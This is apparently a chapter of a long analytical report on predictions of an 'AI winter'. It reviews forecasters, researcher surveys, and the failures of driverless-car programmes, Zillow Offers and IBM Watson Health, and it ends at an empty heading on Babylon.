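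*Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (Popular Science, 2018) quoted the most precise forecast, which came from Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon. He said developers would have to cut safety drivers' interventions by more than 60% every year to launch driverless cars in the early 2020s. The magazine put the real reduction at 20% in some years and below 10% in others. Four yearly cuts of 20% leave about 41% of the interventions, and one cut of 60% leaves 40%, so progress that takes three years at 60% would take about twelve at 20%.

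Moore's estimate included a number that people could check as the years passed, and the companies did miss their dates. But the estimate was about cars, and the second mistake Mitchell described gives a reason not to extend it to the rest of AI. Driving depends heavily on seeing and moving, which are hardest for machines, so slow progress on the road was poor evidence about translation or writing. Piekniewski called Moravec's paradox the only AI problem really worth solving, which may be why he judged the rest of AI by driving, but investors did not judge it that way. Marcus's condition was largely met without the downturn he feared, although he had written only that it "could" happen.

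Piekniewski had made his prediction hard to disprove. When critics pointed out that enthusiasm for AI was as high as ever, he answered that hype is "a lagging indicator". The field's main conference had just sold out in minutes. He didn't count this against his prediction, though in May he had counted a drop in tweets in its favour. He did publish corrections. He had written that AI still could not beat the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and on 1 November he added a note that OpenAI had done it.

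In 2022 the trigger was IBM's sale of Watson Health to a private equity firm for what analysts called salvage value. The physician Shravani Durbhakula asked whether the sale might signal a third AI winter in her MedCity News article, *IBM dumping Watson Health is an opportunity to reevaluate artificial intelligence*. She did not fully answer the question, but argued that hospital records are full of errors, that doctors disagree about what the data mean, and that AI trained on such data will go wrong.

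If she was right, the problem was specific to medical records and didn't affect companies that used AI for advertising or translation. Her premises supported at most a downturn in health care AI. Her suggestion of a wider AI winter would have been confirmed only if buyers in other industries had cut their own AI budgets in response to Watson's failure. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and businesses hurried to try it.

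### The replies

Researchers responded to talk of a new AI winter in an AIhub conversation in March 2020. Steve Hanson replied that some of deep learning's many applications would fail by chance, which is a good answer to any list of failed products. He also thought AI's position had changed since the 1980s, when there was too little data, the networks were tiny and the problems were "more like hobbies".

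Hanson's advice to watch government funding is less convincing. In the 1980s that funding fell only after private buyers had left, so it was a late sign. He gave a better account later in the same conversation, when he said that companies have to respond to results much faster than universities do, and that an overhyped device that failed dramatically could cause a backlash. He also thought AI was likely to succeed in health care, because deep learning seemed good at detecting cancers, though he expected doctors to resist it.

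Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University explained why particular products might fail even if the technology was sound. A colleague in industry had told him that when Google applied deep learning to speech recognition, its engineers had twenty years' experience of speech and could use the new method in software that already worked. Managers then asked for something like a self-driving car, for which the company had neither the experience nor the software. On this account, failures should cluster where companies are new to a business, and are better evidence about the company than about AI. The colleague still worried that corporate funding might not last until the harder projects succeeded.

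Michael Littman, who had once been more worried, pointed out that people already used AI on a large scale. *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 newsletter article from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, made a similar argument about revenue. It acknowledged that DeepMind had cost its parent company $570 million, which some observers feared could shake confidence across the industry, but found little sign of a winter because AI was earning significant money elsewhere. This reply addressed funding most directly and was the one least available to the makers of expert systems in 1987, but it does not show that revenue will cover whatever investors choose to spend.

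### What AI researchers expected

The warnings and replies came from a few dozen people. Surveys reached many more, but their questions were mostly about when machines would match humans, not whether funding would fall.

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. For the 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) questioned 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, regardless of whether anyone would use them. A separate team asked a similar question in late 2019, amid talk of a new AI winter, and published the answers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

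| Survey | Source | Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | 2061 |
| Late 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | 2060 |
| 2022 | Grace and colleagues | 2060 |
| 2023 | Grace and colleagues | 2047 |

The wider research community had not lost confidence by late 2019. The one hint of pessimism is that researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. Forecasts hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier within a year, after the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers seem to have reacted to the breakthrough without anticipating it.

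The dates are not very reliable, because small changes in wording move them a long way. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2116, almost seventy years later than the one for tasks. Respondents asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked for the probability in a given year put it 34 years away. The jump in 2023 does not depend on this difference in wording, since even 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

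Most respondents also said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there than in the first. The median respondent had worked in their area for five years, roughly 2018 to 2023, so this is firsthand testimony against a plateau during the years of the warnings. Respondents also thought that halving funding over the previous decade would have slowed AI considerably, although they thought the falling cost of computing mattered more.

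Researchers were too cautious about mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven puzzles that each carry a million-dollar reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), 339 experts gave a median 60% chance that AI would help to solve one by 2040. AIhub reported that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the help of an AI model. The communities behind Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Because a person worked with the model, the result doesn't exactly match the 2023 question, but that difference hardly explains a gap of 24 years.

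A 2025 survey seems to offer the sceptics more support. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, drew on 475 respondents, two thirds of them academics. According to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*, 76% thought that adding computing power and data to current systems was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. But respondents chose which topics to answer, so the 76% may come from a smaller group. Only 36% of all respondents, about 170 people, answered the questions on hype, and 79% of those denied that the public's view of AI matched reality. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* concludes from this that the public overrates AI, but someone who thought the public underrated it would have given the same answer. Researchers who doubt that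 current methods will lead to AGI can also still expect those methods to make money for decades.

Opinion has since moved further from the worries of 2018. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compared 264 panel members' answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026, and found that they had come to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050, which amounts to roughly a 40% chance by 2050. These figures don't show whether experts now expect AGI sooner or later than researchers did in 2023, because this definition of AGI covered only non-physical work and required the panel's agreement.

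By November 2026, experts were saying that superintelligent AI might arrive the next year (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. They would have little reason to want that if they thought progress was stalling.

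### Marcus's argument in 2026

Marcus is still warning, but his main argument is now about profit. In August 2025, Lichtenberg (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *‘It’s almost tragic’* that a backlash after OpenAI released GPT-5 was proving Marcus right. Marcus himself did not think the end might be near until more than a year later.

Marcus observes that AI companies use similar methods and data, so none can keep a lead for long and they compete on price. Training a new model and running it for customers are both very expensive. One recent family of Anthropic's models reportedly cost $10 billion to train. Businesses that find the systems unreliable get too little out of them to pay high prices. The companies therefore make little or no profit while investors put in trillions. He also thinks several companies depend on financing from the chip maker Nvidia, and that this financing could stop.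 He read the fall in AI share prices in autumn 2026 as a bubble bursting.

Marcus allows that AI systems may be getting better, and argues only that they may not be improving fast enough to justify the money invested in them. This argument is stronger than the one of 2018, but narrower. If he is right, investors will lose a great deal of money, as they did on internet companies after 2000. Those losses would mean that a bubble had burst, but would not by themselves amount to an AI winter.

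Marcus admits that high valuations lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected and that he could be wrong again about the timing. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) also argues that the leading companies are doing something irreversible and very dangerous. He can hold both views, since a technology can lose money and do harm, but in the second he assumes much more capable systems than those he criticised in 2018.

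### How far to trust the forecasts

Both sides had something to gain. Piekniewski offered his own design, the Predictive Vision Model, as a better path than deep learning. Marcus had run an AI start-up, which Uber bought. Mind Matters belongs to a centre that holds that only a mind can create a mind, so a failure of AI would help its case. On the other side, DeepMind depended on its parent company's patience, and DeepLearning.AI taught courses in the subject. Sabine Hauert of the University of Bristol told the others in the AIhub conversation that they were probably "a biased crowd". These motives are a reason to check the arguments, but they don't show which side was right.

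The lack of dates did more damage. A winter in 2035 would let Piekniewski say that he had been right in 2018, and no number of good years can prove him wrong. The optimists were no better, since "just getting started" has no deadline either. Some researchers would like to fix this. In the AAAI survey, 59% of those who answered the questions on hype wanted a public record of predictions that someone would check regularly. (The chapter's own breakdown, 40% who agreed and 29% who strongly agreed, adds up to 69%.)

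People have begun to keep such records, and the results don't favour the pessimists. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group who made forecasts for 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth. The group leaned towards optimism. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected AI to match people at everything by 2030. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider range of forecasts over eighteen months and found that forecasting specialists and the general public had been the most over-cautious. AI researchers were also too cautious, but less so, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

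These scores cover a short and unusually fast period, and they come from people who already expected rapid progress. They are also weak evidence about funding in a bad year. The only winter scenario with a deadline is still Drew McDermott's from 1984. Mitchell quotes it as a warning, and much of it came true within its five-year deadline, although McDermott had thought it unlikely.

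## Driverless cars and automated house buying

The best-documented failures of AI products outside medicine were in driverless cars and automated house buying. Unlike most forecasters of an AI winter, the makers of driverless cars gave dates for their predictions. They missed those dates, and several then gave up. In the same years, Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars by relying on software to forecast the resale prices of houses it bought.

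### Promises with dates

| Company | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | August 2016: cars with no steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing services in 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI in October 2022, with no such car in service |
| Tesla | October 2016: a car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| General Motors | November 2017: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise first carried the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
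| Tesla | April 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began paid rides in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

Driverless cars were available to the public at roughly the time the car makers had promised them, but on a very small scale. By Ford's deadline, people could already hail one from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) puts Waymo's driverless mileage there that year at 74,000, about as much as six ordinary American motorists drive in a year. By 2024 it was 20.9 million.

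### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

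The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at 45 mph, so she was roughly 350 feet away, and a car braking hard from that speed can stop in about 100 feet. But the software kept changing her label between vehicle, cyclist and unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting where she would go, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

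The system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, even if braking would have made the crash less severe. The company relied on the human operator instead. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

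Uber had also removed several protections. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving, and it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera pointed at the operator, but Uber rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the source of several contributing causes. It also faulted Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

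The software did fail, but the car was a prototype, and Uber employed an operator because it expected mistakes. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) therefore class the crash as a case of missing safety features in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, a study of AI systems that do not work. Piekniewski treated the crash as the event that punctured the AI bubble, but most of the investigators' findings are about how one company ran its tests.

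### Why the owners gave up

Uber's driverless programme appears to have ended slowly after its crash, although Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and a later one involving Cruise were enough to shut down driverless programmes. Uber was testing on public roads again by December 2018 and kept its driverless-car unit for two more years. In December 2020 it handed the unit to Aurora, a driverless-vehicle start-up, in exchange for shares, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Uber had promised investors that it would become profitable by its own measure in 2021, and the unit was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

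Argo AI had no comparable crash. It started running cars without drivers in Miami and Austin five months before it closed. Ford said Argo had been unable to attract new investors. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and moved its effort to driver-assistance features it could sell sooner. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said that "profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale are a long way off".

Of the driverless car companies, Cruise came closest to closing because of a crash. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet underneath it as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles. General Motors kept funding Cruise for another year, and by then had spent more than $10 billion on it. When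 GM stopped funding the taxis in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market".

Owners choose which explanation to give, and blaming a distant market is less embarrassing than blaming their own engineers. But General Motors' reason would be odd if the technology had failed, because it implies that another company's cars were working.

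*A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022), published in Fortune eight days before Argo closed, reported that 14 recently listed companies in the driverless-car business had lost 81% of their value on average. Part of that loss reflected a steep fall that year in the shares of newly listed technology companies of all kinds. Oreskovic expected the industry to recover eventually, but also mentioned an argument in Bloomberg Businessweek that the cars would be stuck in testing until a breakthrough gave computers something like human reasoning.

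The same newsletter reported that Stability AI, which made an image generator, had just raised $101 million, and that Jasper, which sold software for writing marketing copy, had raised $125 million. Investors were leaving one use of AI and funding another in the same week, which fits a downturn in one sector.

### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Waymo kept operating, with money from Google's parent company, Alphabet. By September 2026 it served 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). The following month it let anyone with its app hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In September it gave 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier.

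Those California figures come from the state's regulator, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, also found less flattering ones there. Between July and September, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the state were driven without a passenger. Remote staff had to help a car about four times for every hundred rides. Waymo had also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the end of July. A company can provide many rides and still lose money, so the number of rides does not show that the business makes money.

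The safety evidence is much better than it was for any of the programmes that closed. Four sets of figures compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers:

- An early study covered 7.1 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types across driverless operators, summarises it.
- An analysis of insurance claims covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives its results.
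- The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers finance, examined about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues carried out the study, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes it.
- Waymo publishes running totals, which reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026.

| Figures | Miles | Waymo's cars compared with human drivers |
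|---|---|---|
| Early study | 7.1 million | 80% fewer crashes with injuries |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property-damage claims |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 81% fewer crashes with injuries, 68% fewer of the kind people report to the police |
| Waymo's totals | 271.3 million | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries |

The IIHS study deserves the most weight, because its researchers do not work for Waymo. Driverless operators have had to report even trivial contact, while ordinary drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found that driverless cars in San Francisco had 35% fewer crashes than human drivers, whereas Waymo's figures for the city show 90% fewer crashes with injuries.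 The two results are not directly comparable. Waymo's covers only crashes with injuries, and it adjusts the human figure for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while the IIHS researchers used the human figure for the whole urban area. They also found that driverless cars in Austin did 4% worse than human drivers, on a small sample.

All four comparisons have limits. The mileage figures come from Waymo, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so 271 million miles is too few for a useful comparison of deaths. Individual cases also continue to cause alarm, such as one the NTSB is investigating, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica and caused minor injuries. Even so, Waymo's advantage in crashes with injuries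 was 80% at 7 million miles and 82% at 271 million, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

Tesla, a late entrant, is Waymo's main challenger. Its Austin fleet seemed to be running without supervisors by August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In early September the company announced its first million unsupervised miles (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). It has begun selling the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, to a limited group of buyers (Digital Journal, 2026, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*). For one week in October Tesla's taxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's did, but Waymo was still driving seven times as many nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

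By December Tesla put its total at 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company had not said whether this included miles with a supervisor aboard. Without that detail, nobody can calculate a crash rate to compare with Waymo's. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has meanwhile promised another date. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, reports that he is "99% confident" unsupervised driving will work everywhere on Earth in 2027. Musk was more cautious minutes later, when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab.

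So driverless cars did come to work in mapped cities, but later than promised. The evidence for this comes mostly from one company, Waymo, whose success shows that the task was possible but not that Argo or Cruise would have managed it with more money. No one has built a car that can drive itself in all conditions, which is what many people thought they had been promised. Mitchell was right in 2021 that self-driving cars had turned out to be much harder than many people expected. Getting them to work in mapped cities took several more years and many billions of dollars, and only a company with a very rich and patient owner could wait that long.

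### How Zillow lost money on houses

Zillow was already famous for the "Zestimate", a free online estimate of what a house is worth. In 2018 it began buying houses under the name Zillow Offers. When an owner asked for an offer, Zillow forecast what the house would sell for a few months later and offered that amount minus its costs and a fee. If the owner accepted, Zillow made repairs and put the house back on the market.

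The profit on each house was small compared with its price, so a small error in forecasting the resale price could turn it into a loss. Suppose a company expects to resell a house for $400,000 and to spend $30,000 on repairs, interest and selling costs. It buys the house for $362,000, which leaves an expected profit of $8,000, or 2% of the resale price. If the house sells for 3% less than forecast, the company receives $388,000 and loses $4,000.

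A home-buying company can lose money even when its forecasts are right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose ten identical houses will each resell for $400,000, and the software values five at $420,000 and five at $380,000. The company subtracts $30,000 for costs and $8,000 for profit, so it offers $382,000 for each of the first five and $342,000 for each of the others. The owners could each net about $360,000 from an ordinary sale, so they accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. The company loses $12,000 on each house it buys, or $60,000 in total. If all ten owners had accepted, it would have made $80,000.

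Economists call this adverse selection. A buyer can guard against it by bidding lower, but will then buy fewer houses. A downturn in the whole market is harder to guard against, because every forecast is too high at once and buying more houses only increases the loss.

House prices rose extremely fast in the first half of 2021 and more slowly after the summer, just as Zillow was buying at record speed. The company bought 9,680 houses between July and September and sold 3,032. An error of $12,000 on each house it bought comes to about $116 million.

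On 2 November Zillow announced that it would close its house-buying business. It told shareholders that it had cut the book value of its houses by $304 million, expected to lose another $240–265 million in the fourth quarter, and would dismiss about a quarter of its staff. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". According to the company's accounts, that segment lost $881 million before tax in 2021. Zillow as a whole lost less, $528 million, because its advertising business still made money.

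Barton blamed the market. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, a Wall Street Journal article published two weeks later, put more of the blame on managers, who had raised offers to catch up with a rival, Opendoor. If so, the forecasts were only part of the problem. But rivals also struggled when the market weakened. Redfin closed its house-buying business in November 2022, and Opendoor lost about $1.4 billion that year, which suggests that the business was fragile whoever ran the software.

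### Three causes of failure

The cases differ in what went wrong, and so in what they imply for other uses of AI.

| Cause | Examples | What follows for other uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not work | Uber's prototype, which could not follow a pedestrian away from a crossing | The task may be too hard, or the developer may not have been ready |
| The model worked, but not where people used it | Zillow's price estimates, once the company staked money on them | Others who move a model to a new setting run the same risk |
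| The model worked and the business did not | Argo AI, and Cruise by the end | Very little, because another company may succeed |

Raji and colleagues give good examples of a model that never worked and a model used in the wrong context. The first is Idaho's formula for setting Medicaid payments for disabled people. In building it, the state had to throw out two thirds of its records because of errors and data that made no sense. The second is Amazon's face-recognition service, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots when the American Civil Liberties Union ran it with the default settings. Amazon answered that the police should use a much stricter setting, although its own promotional material had used the looser ones.

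Zillow belongs in the second row because how accurate a model needs to be depends on how people use it. In 2021 the company put the median error of its Zestimates at about 7% for houses not on the market, so half were off by more than that. An error of 7% hardly matters to someone curious about a neighbour's house, but overpaying by 7% would ruin a buyer with a margin of 2%. Zillow also inspected the houses it bought, so its offers were probably more accurate than its Zestimates. Zillow could equally go in the third row, since a patient company with cheaper repairs might have survived the same errors.

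Raji and colleagues have no category for the third cause, because they collected only cases in which the technology's failure did harm. They do have a category for false claims, which the table leaves out. ScaleFactor, a start-up, attracted investors by claiming that its AI could replace a small firm's accountants. Former employees said that dozens of human accountants did most of the work, so the company's failure is not evidence about whether AI can do accounts.

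People who drew lessons about AI from these failures often ignored such differences. In January 2022 VentureBeat called the sale of IBM's Watson Health and a new scheme for rating driver-assistance systems "twin developments" and drew one lesson from them about the limits of AI. The rated systems steer and brake while a driver watches the road, so they aren't driverless. The scheme assessed whether they stop drivers from looking away, which wouldn't help a hospital decide whether to buy software.

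### Failures that people hear about

A case report can explain one failure in detail, as the NTSB's does, but it can't show how often products fail. Raji and colleagues started with more than 800 cases from a database to which journalists contribute, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology had failed. They wanted to describe kinds of failure, so their list leaves out systems that worked.

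Case reports also don't show whether automated vehicles are getting safer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared the number of reported incidents involving these vehicles with the number per million miles driven. The count rose very slightly over time, while the rate fell. Both trends could be due to chance, and the rate is rough because it divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. But a reader of news reports would see only the count, which can rise even as the cars become safer.

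The best-known failures also come from industries that have to disclose them. Raji and colleagues suggest that failures are most visible in health care partly because medicine already had rigorous ways of testing products, and they note the transport industry's long history of accident investigations. Zillow had to publish its losses because it was a listed company. A private firm that dropped a bad hiring program had no such duty, so the record also misses many failures. Nobody can tell from the cases alone whether it misses more failures than successes.

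Some of those successes were used on a very large scale. Google said in 2018 that its translation service was handling 143 billion words a day. Visa reported in 2019 that its AI had checked more than 127 billion card transactions the year before, in about a millisecond each, and was helping banks prevent about $25 billion of fraud a year. The $25 billion is Visa's own estimate of the extra fraud that would have happened without the system, and Visa had a product to sell. Still, nobody disputes that the system was in daily use, and few cardholders would have said they were using an AI product.

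Speech recognition and the selection of online advertisements were just as routine by then, and got as little attention. Raji and colleagues did include translation in their catalogue of failures. Microsoft had announced in 2018 that its system translated Chinese into English as accurately as human translators, but outside researchers found that it did not when they judged whole documents instead of single sentences. People could still use the system to read a web page.

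## Watson Health and Babylon

The two failures people cited most often as signs of an AI winter were both in health care. IBM set up Watson Health in 2015 and agreed to sell most of it in January 2022. Babylon collapsed in August 2023, less than two years after investors had valued it at $4.2 billion. Both companies had advertised their AI heavily, so it was natural to blame the AI. One way to test that explanation is to ask whether each company would have failed even if its model had never made a mistake. If so, the failure is mainly evidence about hospitals, contracts or managers.

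### From a quiz show to cancer

In February 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show whose clues are full of puns and hints. The program searched about 200 million pages of stored text for possible answers and ran many small scoring programs on each one. One scorer might check whether the answer was the right type, such as a city, and another whether the dates fitted. IBM had used thousands of old clues to decide how much weight to give each score. Watson added up the weighted scores and buzzed only if its confidence was high enough.

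The method could produce strange mistakes. For a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", Watson answered "Toronto", because the category was only one of many pieces of evidence. Its confidence rating for that answer was low, but the final round required a response.

Watson's design suited quiz clues because IBM had many past clues with correct answers, and the answer to nearly every new clue already existed in writing. Cancer treatment offers neither advantage. A patient receives one course of treatment, so researchers can't tell from the records whether another would have worked better.

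### How Watson for Oncology chose a treatment

A doctor using Watson for Oncology entered details such as the type and stage of the cancer and the patient's age and other illnesses. The program sorted possible treatments into three groups (recommended, for consideration and not recommended) and listed published articles in support. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading cancer hospital in New York, had trained it.

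IBM said that the program covered 13 cancers and based its advice on data from real patients, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018). But the medical news site STAT had obtained internal IBM slides that contradicted the claim about real patients. Andrew Norden, then Watson Health's deputy chief health officer, had presented them in June and July 2017. Healthcare Dive quotes the phrase "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from the slides.

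The New York doctors had trained the program largely on patients they had made up. According to the slides, there were 635 for lung cancer and only 106 for ovarian cancer. In one test, the program suggested a drug for a lung-cancer patient with severe bleeding, although the drug's label warned against its use in such patients. The hospital said this patient was invented too, and STAT found no deaths resulting from the program's advice. A doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and couldn't use it for most cases.

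Sandeep Konam, whose company Abridge sells AI that summarises medical conversations, argued in Quartz that made-up data can be useful, but that these cases carried the biases and blind spots of a few doctors at one hospital. A more basic limit was that invented patients have no outcomes, so the program could learn what the doctors preferred but not whether their preferences were right. In this respect Watson for Oncology resembled an expert system, even though IBM sold it as a machine that learned from evidence.

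### What agreement with doctors can show

Much of the published evidence for the program came from studies that compared its advice with the decisions of tumour boards, specialists who meet to plan treatment. In the best-known study, published in *Annals of Oncology* in 2018, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues, including Norden, reported that Watson's advice matched the decisions of the board at a hospital in Bengaluru, India, in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. They counted a match if the board's choice was in either of Watson's top two groups of treatments. The board had also reviewed the cases in which its original decision differed from Watson's advice, because some treatments had changed since then.

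Agreement varied much more elsewhere. A Chinese study in *The Oncologist* in 2019 found 96% agreement for ovarian cancer but only 12% for stomach cancer. Stomach cancer is far more common in China than in the United States, and doctors in China often treat it with different drugs.

Even 93% agreement is weak evidence that the program helps patients. If Watson and the board agree on 93 patients out of 100, the program can change treatment only for the other seven, and researchers can't tell from the rate of agreement who was right about them. A program that always agreed with the board would be useless to that hospital, though it might help one that had no specialists. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare how patients fared when their doctors used the program and when they didn't.

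### The MD Anderson project

MD Anderson, a large cancer hospital in Houston, worked with IBM on a separate system called the Oncology Expert Advisor. It was supposed to analyse the records of people with lung cancer and leukaemia so that doctors could "offer care advice and match patients with clinical trials", in the words of the university's audit, quoted in ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017). The project began in 2012 and cost $62.1 million, but the hospital never put the system into use, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*.

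The audit reviewed purchasing and gave no opinion on the quality of the AI, though people often cite it as proof that Watson didn't work. The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin's abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn't follow standard procedures* (2017) reports the auditors' finding that the hospital had skirted the university's procurement rules. Most of the agreements with IBM and the consultants PricewaterhouseCoopers had not gone through competitive bidding, and the consultants were hired to write a business plan for products that did not yet exist.

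The hospital had also changed its patient-record software during the project, and nobody adapted the Advisor to the new records. In MedCity News, Shravani Durbhakula calls this the technical reason the partnership ended. It explains why the system couldn't be used with current patients, but not why the hospital decided against paying to reconnect it. Excellent results would have given the hospital a strong reason to pay.

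MD Anderson doesn't seem to have given up on the idea. Becker's Hospital Review's *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* says the hospital was looking for other contractors to take over IBM's role. If a customer blames the supplier and looks for another, its disappointment won't lead to an AI winter.

### The companies IBM bought

Watson for Oncology got most of the attention, but most of Watson Health's products and customers came from companies that IBM had bought. Doug Meil, who has written a memoir about one of these companies, describes the acquisitions in *What Happened to Watson Health?* in Communications of the ACM. In 2015 and 2016 IBM bought Explorys and Phytel, which analysed patient data; Merge, which made software for medical images; and Truven, which analysed insurance claims.

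IBM pressed the companies it acquired to replace their technology with its own, which staff called "Blue Washing". One of them, Explorys, went to great trouble to move to IBM's version of Hadoop, a system for handling very large data sets, and IBM then discontinued that version. IBM also wanted to rebuild every product on its own cloud service, which Meil says charged them the same prices as the public and did less than the services they already had. Managers put off improving the existing products. Customers began cancelling contracts in 2017, and in May 2018 IBM laid off many of the staff. Meil saw this from inside an acquired company, so he may underrate IBM's reasons. Still, customers who cancelled because a database had stopped improving weren't rejecting AI.

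Darrow (2017) reports in *Has IBM Watson's AI Technology Fallen Victim to Hype?* that some large companies new to Watson had a different complaint. They had expected a finished product but found a set of technologies that someone would have to combine on site.

It is hard to say how much IBM lost, because it published no total for development and marketing. IBM said in 2016 that it had spent more than $4 billion on acquisitions for Watson Health, including $2.6 billion for Truven. Its chief executive declined to publish Watson's revenue, saying she wanted to protect a young business. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Watson Health took in about $1 billion a year and made no profit. When IBM sold the data and software to the private equity firm Francisco Partners, neither side disclosed the price, but Bloomberg put it at more than $1 billion. If both reports are right, the buyer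 paid roughly one year's revenue, and IBM recovered perhaps a quarter of what it had spent on acquisitions.

Francisco Partners renamed the business Merative later in 2022. Merative kept selling the insurance-claims databases, the imaging software and a reference guide to drugs, most of which had existed before IBM bought them. Many of Watson Health's customers therefore kept the same products, without the Watson name.

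### How Babylon's symptom checker worked

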